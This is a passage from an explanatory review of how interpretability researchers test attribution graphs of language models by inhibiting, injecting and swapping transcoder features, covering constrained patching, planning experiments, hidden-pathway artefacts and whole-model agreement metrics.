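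For "Aunt Sally", the researchers found that the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as such a name by carrying information from the preceding word, "Aunt". To test this, they suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only where the selected heads used them to calculate attention. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

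This took changes to about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. The graph had identified a mechanism that mattered, but the researchers suspect that unfrozen heads partly compensate for its loss, as in the self-repair experiments.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer, more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. Kamath and colleagues supported this account by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. They couldn't fully explain how the model recognized 1945 as correct, however, because the inputs from the question were hidden by error nodes, which represent the activity that the replacement fails to reconstruct.

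The method also showed that when Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, some heads respond when the colour and object match, and others when they don't. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question, as one might expect. The inputs from the "banana" token didn't clearly explain the different answers, but the heads carrying them did. Ordinary attribution graphs add the contributions of all heads together, so they don't show which heads carried the inputs.

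With transcoders, two features several layers apart can affect each other through many sequences of heads. If each layer has ten heads and information can also bypass them, there are 11⁵, or about 160,000, routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The drawback is that effects through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only close to the prompt under study. The method also doesn't automatically identify why a head ignored other positions, although attention depends on competition among positions.

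Others have tried to replace attention with readable features. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research publication, describes multitoken transcoders, whose features move information between positions using mixtures of the original heads' attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues also tried these but found that errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a public tool for graphs that combine transcoders with sparse attention features, developed by the research group OpenMOSS. The tool works on Qwen3-1.7B and lists the pairs of features that explain which positions each attention feature attends to. The announcement gives no figures for how well the combined model reproduces the original, so it doesn't show whether OpenMOSS has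 avoided the build-up of errors.

A different approach is to change the network so that its attention is easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make most of its attention connections inactive. Explaining 90% of the attention behind a graph edge then took, on average, about one-sixteenth as many pairs of positions as in the original model. The graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained GPT-2, and someone would still have to show that the original uses the same circuits.

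## Inhibiting and exciting features in the original network

To test a graph's predictions, a researcher first has to translate "silence this feature" into a change in the outputs of the original network's MLP layers.

### From a feature to a change in the network

The translation is simple for a per-layer transcoder (PLT). In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen run the transcoder on the MLP's input to get a list of feature activations $z$, edit some of them to get $z'$, and add the difference to the real MLP's output:

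$$\Delta = W_{dec}\,(z' - z)$$

If a feature's activation is 4 and the researcher sets it to zero, $\Delta$ is $-4$ times the feature's decoder vector. The rest of the MLP's output stays the same, including the part that the transcoder did not reconstruct.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature writes to many layers, so changing its output at one layer alters only part of its effect. A researcher might add the change at every layer while the network runs, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that this can count the same effect twice. Suppose a layer 1 feature writes 3 units along some direction at layer 2 and 2 units at layer 3. In the original network, layer 3 writes its 2 units only because it reads the 3 from layer 2. Doubling the feature should give 6 and 4. But once layer 2 writes 6, layer 3 writes 4 in response, so adding the feature's extra 2 units there brings the total to 6 instead of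 4. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the network normally and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers and calculate what each MLP output in that range would be with the altered feature.
3. Fix those outputs at the calculated values (6 and 4 in the example), so that they cannot respond to one another.
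4. Let the MLP layers after the range compute as usual from what they receive.

The range has to end before the last layer, or no MLP could respond. Where it ends also determines what the experiment can show. Suppose feature A in layer 1 excites B in layer 5, which excites C in layer 9. If the range ends at layer 4, inhibiting A can weaken B, and the network's own layers can pass the change on to C. If the range ends at layer 8, every MLP output between B and C is fixed, so C changes only through what A writes to it directly.

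The graph can help a researcher choose the range. When the 18-layer model completes the acronym prompt with "DAG", the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups of features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of inhibiting "Analytics" to level off as the end of the range approached layer 13, then shrink as the range extended to include those groups.

Their alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range so that each can respond to earlier changes. This includes knock-on effects, but only as the transcoder calculates them, and errors build up each time it encodes and decodes the activity. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because its changes are more precise.

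They also hold attention patterns at their values from the unperturbed run. This matches the assumption behind the graph, so a mismatch can't come from changes in attention. But a circuit could then pass the test even if the freely running network would respond to the same change by attending to different words.

### Two pathways through one sum

Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". In the graph, one pathway finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 ("_6") and a number ending in 9 ("_9") excite a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which excites features for sums ending in 5. A second pathway estimates the sum from rough values of the two numbers and leads to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the two pathways give 95.

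To test this, the researchers inhibited each group of features by setting it to the negative of its normal value. Inhibiting either "_6" or "_9" suppressed the whole last-digit pathway but left the magnitude pathway mostly intact. The model answered 98 with "_6" inhibited and 91 with "_9" inhibited. Both answers have the right tens digit but the wrong last digit, as expected from the graph.

The graph predicted which part of the answer would go wrong, but not which digit would replace it. Treating both numbers as ending in 9 would explain the 98, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. But by the same logic, inhibiting "_9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers not to make much of this pattern.

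In the reverse experiment, inhibiting the rough-value features suppressed the magnitude pathway without affecting the last-digit pathway. The two results have the form of a double dissociation. They count against the idea that inhibition simply makes the model worse at sums, because general damage would not spare a different pathway each time.

This evidence approaches a double dissociation but falls short of a complete one for three reasons. First, neuropsychologists compare performance on two tasks, whereas much of this evidence is about feature activity within one task. The behavioural counterpart would be wrong answers that keep the last digit when the magnitude pathway is inhibited, and wrong answers that keep the approximate size when the last-digit pathway is inhibited. Second, the experiment tests only one sum. Third, the same transcoder supplied both the features to inhibit and the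 features used to measure the damage. Tim Shallice's warning also applies, since even a complete double dissociation would not prove that the pathways are separate modules.

The companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), tested a more exact prediction. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in academic citations. One prompt cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, as the new feature's label implies, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the original lookup feature had only a weak direct effect on the output and changed the prediction mainly by weakening the features for the sum. The result therefore supports an intermediate step as well as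 the label.

### Replacing an intermediate concept

Lindsey and colleagues used a similar replacement model to study factual recall. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to excite "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

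Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When the researchers then inhibited the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

This resembles a stimulation experiment, but it is more informative than activating a "say Sacramento" feature, which would only show that the feature promotes its own word. The "California" features could have made the model say "California" or "Los Angeles". The model gave the capital instead, which suggests that the network's remaining steps used California in place of the original state.

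A few successful swaps don't show how often the method works. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured its success rate on Gemma-2-2B, an open model, with a public CLT. They automatically grouped features by how they responded to varied prompts, and ran 44,596 interventions. For all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states, they tried to change the model's answer from one state's capital to the other's. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let attention change in response to the interventions.

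They succeeded on 72.8% of pairs. Random sets with the same number of features in each layer succeeded on 0.7%, and sets chosen for their high influence in the graph succeeded on 4.2%. The results varied by topic:

| Answer to be changed | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author who created a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
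| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Each figure counts a pair as a success if any of several attempts worked. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital features (or their equivalents), and searched for a better strength when the default failed. They searched similarly with the random sets, so the gap between the columns is good evidence that the labels matter. But a researcher who fixed one combination and strength in advance should not expect a 72.8% success rate.

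In three of the four topics, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, although they rarely produced the intended new one. An inhibition experiment can therefore suppress the original answer through general disruption, much as silencing one area of a finch's brain can disturb another. Redirecting the answer to a particular alternative is stronger evidence than suppressing it.

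### Replacing a planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a line about a carrot that ends in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ends in "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word.

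They then inhibited those features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, trying each position in turn. The last word changed only when they injected the feature at the line break. This is a useful control, comparable to heating a neuron near Fdg in the fly. If the feature just made the model more likely to write "green", injecting it at other positions should have worked too.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Most of these poems gave the model no reason to end on that word, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The injection also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line about boxes of books, the model normally described them as stacked to the ceiling, but with "rabbit" injected, it wrote about stories that make the pages hop and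 bounce.

The 70% measures how often an injected plan controls the line, not how often the model plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The CLT may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan. In neuroscience terms, the injections show that the features are sufficient in a working network. The evidence that the model uses them on its own is that they are active before the line and that suppressing them changes it.

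### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen asked whether open models plan in the same way, and set out what would count. On their definition, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word later, at least one token after the next.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words beforehand that prepare for it.

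Their example is a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model might already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from producing "Austin", which would satisfy the forward condition. But the model can produce "is" without representing which city comes next, so the backward condition would probably fail. Reading a future word from a network's activity satisfies neither condition, because the network might not use that information.

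Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "accountant", a model has to write "an" first. All the models did well on sentences that need "a", the more common article. Only the 14-billion-parameter model also did reliably well on sentences that need "an", while the two smallest always wrote "a".

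The researchers set the features for the planned word to zero where a model was right and multiplied them by five where it was wrong. Removing the features lowered the probability of "an" and boosting them raised it, but neither had much effect on sentences that need "a". The planned word therefore seems to matter mainly when the model has to produce "an" despite its bias toward the more common "a". Multiplying random features by five didn't help.

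Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often got "an" wrong. These models had fewer planning features active on the sentences they got wrong than on those they got right. So they seem to have the later part of the mechanism but often fail to activate it. Upward steering can thus show that a route exists even where the model doesn't normally use it enough to succeed.

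The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly, without acting through later features. To test this, they changed the planning features but held all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect therefore depended on later features responding, which fits the graph, where "accountant" excites a "say *an*" feature.

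The result for the couplets differed from Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a new rhyme by 7, values they found by manual search. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, even the largest rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time, so 40% is a better result than it sounds.

To test backward planning, they took the original second line and the steered one, removed the last word from each, and had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the steered line had set up the rhyme, the model should have found the rhyme more easily from that line, but it was equally successful with both. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steering changed the earlier words more than ordinary random sampling did, but those changes didn't make the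 rhyme easier to reach.

This result shows that the second condition needs its own test, because an intervention can change both the middle and the end of a line even if the middle was not written to lead up to the end. The evidence for Haiku is stronger than a change in wording alone, since the new lines visibly lead up to "rabbit" or "green". Still, exchanging the last words between lines would be a stricter test than judging the examples by eye. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since they used different models and different types of transcoder, and one used features for whole words while the other used features for sounds.

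### Effects that the method nearly guarantees

Some apparent confirmations follow from the experiment's setup. In the earlier invented example, the "France" feature adds 2.0 to the preactivation of "say Paris". If a researcher inhibits "France" in all the layers between the two features, with attention fixed, "say Paris" loses that input. The transcoder calculates both what "France" writes and how strongly "say Paris" reads it, so the loss follows arithmetically and would occur even if the original network used neither feature.

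Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They say that direct effects between features are nearly forced to agree with the graph, and are guaranteed to agree when the patch extends to the layer where the target feature reads its input. Suppose the graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of a word. Inhibiting A then weakens B almost automatically. The better test is whether C and the word's probability change as predicted, because the original network has to produce those effects with its own MLP layers.

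Many of the arrows in the published intervention diagrams are therefore weaker evidence than they look. When inhibiting "_6" suppresses the lookup feature for 6 and 9, that suppression may be guaranteed, but the change in the answer from 95 to 98 is not. Flood and colleagues tested whether the fly's Fdg neuron controls feeding by stimulating it and watching the proboscis. Measuring only the signal Fdg releases onto the next cell would have been a mistake comparable to relying on the suppressed lookup feature.

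Lindsey and colleagues reply similarly that effects on the model's output are the most important validation, because output effects are easy to interpret and unaffected by these artefacts. They list two ways a prediction about later features can fail. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or the chain of indirect effects may not exist in the original network. An experiment that could reveal either failure is a severe test in the sense that Vilas and colleagues recommend.

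A change in output shows that the intervention affected the behaviour but not how, because many different chains could lead from the same feature to the same word. Holding later features fixed, as Hanna and Ameisen did, helps to separate these chains, because it removes the knock-on effects and shows how much of the change depended on them.

### Negative multiples and large injections

A lesion removes a component's contribution. Setting a feature to −1 times its normal value goes further, because the feature then writes the opposite of its normal output. Ameisen and colleagues say they often have to do this to change the model's answer, and that setting the features to zero may not be enough. In the acronym circuit, multiplying the feature for saying "A" in the second position by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, while multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect.

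The researchers suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features play the roles the graph assigns them. Suppose a concept adds 10 to the right answer's score, 6 through the selected features and 4 through the unselected features and error terms. Setting the selected features to zero leaves 4. Multiplying them by −1 gives −6 + 4 = −2, which is lower than the 0 that removing the whole concept would give. A factor of about −0.67 would give 0, but a researcher can't calculate it without knowing the missing share.

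This makes their reply plausible but hard to check. A large negative factor would also be needed if the features played only a small part in the behaviour and the intervention forced the network away from the answer. A strict necessity test should therefore include the result with the features set to zero. Hanna and Ameisen included this in the "an" experiment, and the effect was visible without negative values.

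Injecting features raises the corresponding problem for sufficiency. Kupfermann and Weiss required experimenters to activate a neuron in its normal pattern, but Ameisen and colleagues often inject features at activations much higher than normal. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. They injected the synonym features at six times their normal activation, though the answer had already changed at about four times in all three languages.

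The agreement across languages suggests one shared mechanism, since unrelated disturbances would be unlikely to have the same threshold. It doesn't show that the mechanism responds this way at normal activations, where the injection had not yet changed the answer. The same applies to state capitals, where Birardi and Paulo's successful swaps clustered around strengths of 2.4 and 6.9. But they add a feature's scaled output at the downstream layers, so their strengths may include some double-counting and aren't directly comparable with those of constrained patching.

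### Choosing the features and the layers

Researchers usually intervene on supernodes, which are groups of features they choose by hand. Anderson and Sternberg's concern about groups of neurons applies here too. A researcher could also keep adding features to a supernode until the intervention works.

Lindsey and colleagues say that they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention, which rules out adjusting the groups to fit the results. Birardi and Paulo compared ways of choosing features for swaps that aimed to make the model answer "Austin". Groups that a person had made for the target redirected 38 of 49 prompts, automatic groups redirected 40, and random features redirected none. These swaps therefore do not depend on human judgement, although the comparison covers only one target and one kind of question.

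The choice of prompts is harder to defend. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their case studies come from these successes. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a sample of how the model usually works. This is reasonable as long as readers don't mistake the success rate of the published interventions for the method's.

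Ameisen and colleagues also say that they typically try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. An electrophysiologist who moved an electrode until a muscle twitched, and published only that position, would likewise show that some site had an effect. If inhibiting a feature lowered a word's score by 5%, 10% and 60% in three ranges, the published 60% would be accurate but would summarize the three results poorly. The researchers have a reason to search, because constrained patching requires choosing a range, and a bad choice blocks the effects they want to measure.

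Publishing the whole curve would turn this weakness into a test of the graph. The graph often implies which ranges should work, as with the "Analytics" features, so a peak outside those ranges would be evidence against it. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their case-study validation is very coarse, because it usually checks only the direction of an effect on a group of features. They therefore also measured effects across many features and layers.

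### Parallel pathways and strict necessity

Ameisen and colleagues don't require each part of a circuit to be necessary. One reason is how the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One pathway runs from "plays" and "sport" to features for naming sports, and another from "Michael Jordan" to features related to basketball. Inhibiting either starting group greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group. The pathways therefore work in parallel, and each partly supports the answer.

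Suppose only two pathways contribute to the right answer's lead over its nearest rival, one adding 4 and the other 3. Removing either leaves the right answer ahead, so neither would count as necessary, even though together they supply the whole lead. Shiu and colleagues suspected the same problem in the fly's feeding circuit, and self-repair can make it worse in a language model.

The argument against strict necessity is sound, but without that requirement the test is easier to pass, because almost any drop in the answer's score can count as support. A better test is whether the graph correctly predicts the size of the drop. In the example, removing the first pathway should reduce the lead from 7 to 3, removing the second should reduce it to 4, and removing both should reduce it to zero. Getting all three right is harder than passing the necessity test.

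### Activations that the network never reaches

After a large intervention, a network may give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) cite experiments that multiply features by up to 15 as a reason for concern. They tested three other common methods and found that each produced internal states unlike those the network reaches on ordinary inputs.

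A small invented network shows how this can mislead. It has four inputs and three hidden units, and it answers "A" if any hidden unit is active. The third unit computes

$$u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

Two natural inputs, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), belong to class A, and two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), belong to class B. The third unit is zero on all four, so the network never uses it. To turn a B input into an A input, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit's value becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

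The network answers "A", as the researcher predicted, but only because of a unit that no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The same change to the second B input produces "A" through the first unit, which natural A inputs do activate. The output is the same in both cases, but only the second case is evidence about how the network normally recognizes A.

Some changes that put the network in an unusual state have no effect on later computation, and Grant and colleagues regard these as harmless for many purposes. Others seem harmless on the prompts a researcher tests but change the network's answer in other contexts. Whether a change matters also depends on what the researcher is claiming.

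Measuring how often interventions succeed in the wrong way requires a network where the answer is known. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could become active during an intervention. By switching the pathways off, they could see which successful interventions had depended on them.

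Measuring how far an intervention moved the network's state from its normal range did not show whether it worked through the normal mechanism or a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures did worse than guessing in all four models. Interventions that succeeded through the planted pathway tended to leave the network closer to its normal states than those that succeeded through the normal mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can be enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. A modest steering strength therefore does not guarantee that an intervention works through the normal mechanism.

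Looking at what happened after the intervention worked better. The method forces later neurons back into the ranges they have when the network gives the same answer naturally and measures how much of the support for the answer disappears. In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges.

This is encouraging, but the check covers only one kind of hidden pathway. It caught 80% to 94% of the false successes when Liu and Chen planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The check also examines neurons only at the final position, and none of the interventions it assessed steered transcoder features by large factors. The low rate therefore may not apply to the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

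Searching for an intervention that works increases the risk. Liu and Chen trained an algorithm to find directions that changed the answer in the "he" or "she" task. When a planted pathway could push neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the algorithm's successes relied mainly on that pathway. Choosing a steering strength or layer range by hand searches far fewer options, but it also selects for whatever changes the output, regardless of the route.

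How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. Injecting "rabbit" at the line break shows that the feature can control the end of a couplet, even if the injection activates something unusual. To show that Claude 3.5 Haiku normally plans its rhymes this way, researchers must also show that the intermediate steps behave as they do without the injection. They could check this by injecting the feature at activations it reaches naturally and by applying Liu and Chen's test to the layers that follow.

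## Predicting the effects of perturbations across the whole model

A case study tests only a few of the predictions in an attribution graph. Because Ameisen and colleagues chose both the graphs and the layer ranges for their case studies, their successes don't show how often an arbitrary edge would pass the same test. Testing many more graphs by hand would be slow. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts the human effort each graph takes with the millions of features in a production model.

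Ameisen and colleagues therefore added automated measurements that don't depend on anyone's labels. They checked whether a feature's influence score predicts how much ablating that feature changes the answer, and whether one feature's influence on another predicts how much ablating the first changes the second. They also applied identical perturbations to the local replacement model and the original network and compared their responses.

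### Which features affect the answer

Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, so it is safe only if influence predicts the effect of removing a node. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in turn and measured the KL divergence between the original network's output probabilities with and without the ablation. They compared influence with two simpler predictors, the feature's activation and its direct edge to the output. Influence predicted the effects best and activation worst.

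In the earlier "say Paris" example, the "France" feature has no direct edge to the output and acts only through "say Paris". Looking only at direct edges would wrongly suggest that ablating "France" does nothing, whereas its influence score includes the indirect path. Influence scores predict the effects of ablation better than direct edges do, which is evidence that indirect paths in the graphs often correspond to real effects in the original network.

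The researchers measured these relationships by correlating logarithms, which doesn't require influence and effect to be proportional. If every tenfold rise in influence brought a hundredfold rise in KL divergence, the correlation would be 1. This is reasonable because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. But the result shows only that influence helps to identify the larger effects, not that the graph predicts their size or which token would gain probability.

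Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a related test of whether a feature's connections predict its effect on the answer. When a model names the colour of grass, two features that both seem to represent "green" are active. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other does not change it. This second feature connects mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and inhibiting it does change the answer when the question asks for green's code.

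The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five such lookalikes, with one effective feature in each, and asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the candidates. They scored the effective feature's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most activate each feature, Opus averaged 0.457. Adding the features' strongest downstream connections improved the average to 0.381, and adding the words that each feature directly promotes improved it further to 0.355. The connections contain useful information about causal effects, but Opus still often ranked the wrong feature first or second. The score also depends on how well Opus interprets the descriptions, not just on the connections' accuracy.

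### Effects of one feature on another

A graph could identify the features that matter to the answer but connect them wrongly. To test the connections, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the activations of later features. They applied each change from the layer where the feature reads its input to two layers later. Components that were inactive before the ablation might respond to it and dampen its effect, which the graph wouldn't predict.

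The researchers divided each change in a later feature's activation by its original activation, took the absolute value, and compared the result with the graph's influence score. The average Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two lists, was 0.72. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs of features had high influence but no ablation effect, or low influence but a large effect.

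A rank correlation of unsigned effects can hide large errors. In an invented example, three sources contribute +5, −3 and +2 to a target with an activation of 4 and a threshold of 1.

| Source's contribution | Share of influence | Target's activation after removing the source | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| −3 | 0.3 | 7 | 75% |
| +2 | 0.2 | 2 | 50% |

Influence and effect rank the sources in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But the effects are at least twice as large as the influence scores, and removing the second source raises the target's activation instead of lowering it. The correlation would also stay at 1 if removing the first source doubled the target's activation, because that is also a 100% change. The graph's edges have signs, so researchers could test whether the target changes in the predicted direction, but the influence score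 discards the signs.

The measure divides by the original activation, so it also leaves out later features that were off until the ablation switched them on. Some of the agreement is nearly automatic, as it was for direct effects in the case studies. The 0.72 figure combines these easy cases with effects that passed through the original network's own MLP layers. Separate figures for each distance between source and target would show how well the graph predicts the harder cases.

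*DifFRACT* repeats the test on FLUX.1[schnell], an open image generator that processes text and image information in separate streams. In each of 86 graphs from their case studies, the researchers took the 30 features that most influenced other features, ablated them one at a time in the original network, and measured how the preactivations of the other 29 changed. They used per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and let the rest of the network, including attention, respond freely.

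The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explain an image feature and 0.55 for graphs that explain a text feature. Correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. *DifFRACT* treats the image result as evidence that its transcoders are about as faithful as those of Ameisen and colleagues, but the tests differ too much to support that comparison. Letting attention change makes the test harder, and using only the most influential features leaves out the many weak features.

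The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, averaged 0.74 for the text features, well above the Spearman correlation. A few very strong connections, which the graphs predict well, dominate the Pearson correlation. Among weaker connections, two with similar predicted influence can differ tenfold or more in their effects. Researchers can therefore trust a graph's strongest connections more than its ordering of the rest.

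*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* also reports substantial agreement between edges and interventions, for graphs built from sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. In 300 conversations, the researchers added a small amount of each source feature and measured the target's preactivation. They tested only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, so the result can't show how often a strong effect has a weak edge or no edge at all.

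### The same perturbation in both models

The strictest of the three measurements by Ameisen and colleagues compares entire internal states. The researchers perturbed the local replacement model and the original network in the same way at a single token position, with attention patterns frozen in both. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones to get the net change in each model. The two models have identical activations before the perturbation, so any difference between their net changes comes from how they respond to it.

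They used three kinds of perturbation:

- Changing a feature in an earlier layer.
- Adding a feature's encoder vector, the direction the feature reads, to the residual stream.
- Adding a random direction to the residual stream.

Ameisen and colleagues consider changing an earlier feature the most natural perturbation. Perturbing a random direction may have little effect on either model, while the replacement model is most sensitive to perturbations along encoder vectors.

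They compared the changes with two metrics. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. Normalized squared error also depends on length. If $d$ is the change in the original network, $r$ is the change in the replacement, $k$ is the length of $r$ divided by the length of $d$, and $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

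$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert r - d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2} = 1 + k^2 - 2k\cos\theta$$

Suppose a perturbation changes the original network's activity by (3, 4) and the replacement's by (6, 8). The replacement's change is in the right direction, so the cosine similarity is 1, but it is twice as long as it should be. The squared error, divided by the squared length of the original change, is (3² + 4²) / 5² = 1. Cosine similarity alone would make this replacement look perfect, while squared error alone would make it look no better than one that didn't respond at all, which would also have an error of 1.

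One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4. Two random directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions would usually have a cosine similarity near 0, so the replacement captures much of the response. But a replacement with these scores can still make serious mistakes. For example, if a perturbation changed the activity of "Texas" by 3 and "say a capital" by 4 in the original model, but by 0 and 5 in the replacement, the cosine similarity would be 0.8 and the error 0.4, even though the replacement missed the effect on "Texas" completely.

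By the formula, no rescaling could reduce the error below 0.36 when the cosine similarity is 0.8. So one layer after the perturbation, almost all the error probably comes from the direction of the change rather than its length. This is approximate because the published figures are averages over many perturbations.

The errors compound over later layers. Agreement in direction declines gradually, but Ameisen and colleagues describe the effect on magnitude as catastrophic. Small errors in length are enough to cause this. If each layer made the replacement's change 20% too long, the change would be about 6 times the correct length after ten layers. The normalized error would then be about 27, even if the change's direction were perfect.

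The researchers suspect that much of the error in magnitude comes from frozen normalization denominators, which also distorted the prediction in the self-repair example. If a perturbation increases the length of a residual stream vector from 10 to 15, the local replacement model still divides by 10, so the input to its next layer is 1.5 times too large. Freezing the denominators in the original network too would show how much of the error remains.

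### Dictionary size and type of transcoder

Larger dictionaries did better on next-token agreement, reconstruction error and completeness, but not on this test. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of different sizes had similar agreement in direction, with the largest doing slightly worse. Magnitude errors grew faster in larger dictionaries. Frozen denominators can't fully explain this trend, because the local replacement model freezes them at every dictionary size. This is direct evidence that a replacement model can become better at reproducing ordinary activity without becoming better at predicting how the network responds to a change.

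PLTs and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. Squared error depends on the size of the perturbation, so to compare it, Ameisen and colleagues scaled each perturbation to change the next layer by the same proportion. PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest dictionaries their errors built up slightly faster over the following layers. The researchers suggest that CLTs may benefit in later layers because their features write directly to distant layers, so signals take fewer steps. CLTs' clear advantage in replacement scores therefore largely disappears when the models are tested on how they respond to perturbations.

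Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with size in a later study of the same 18-layer model, *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025). They compared the Jacobian of each replacement layer with that of the original MLP layer to measure how similarly the two respond to extremely small changes in their input. The similarity appeared to fall as transcoders grew. It was substantially higher, and more stable, for an alternative in which each sparse unit applies a whole matrix to the input instead of writing along one fixed direction.

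They attribute the difference to how many directions a layer can respond to. Each active transcoder feature reads one direction, so a transcoder layer with 50 active features can respond to at most 50 independent directions, as long as the change is too small to switch any feature on or off. A single matrix unit can respond to dozens or hundreds. This explains why the alternative does better with the same number of active units, but not why larger transcoders do worse, because the limit depends on how many features are active, not how many exist. The researchers also suggest that transcoders break a computation into many specific pieces, such as separate features for different pairs of digits in addition. This may contribute to the decline, but the Jacobian comparison doesn't test whether it does.

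The alternative layers make graphs more unwieldy, and some units have no clear role. In one graph, a "France" unit carries the signal from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, which adds little to the explanation.

### How case studies can succeed when whole-model agreement is poor

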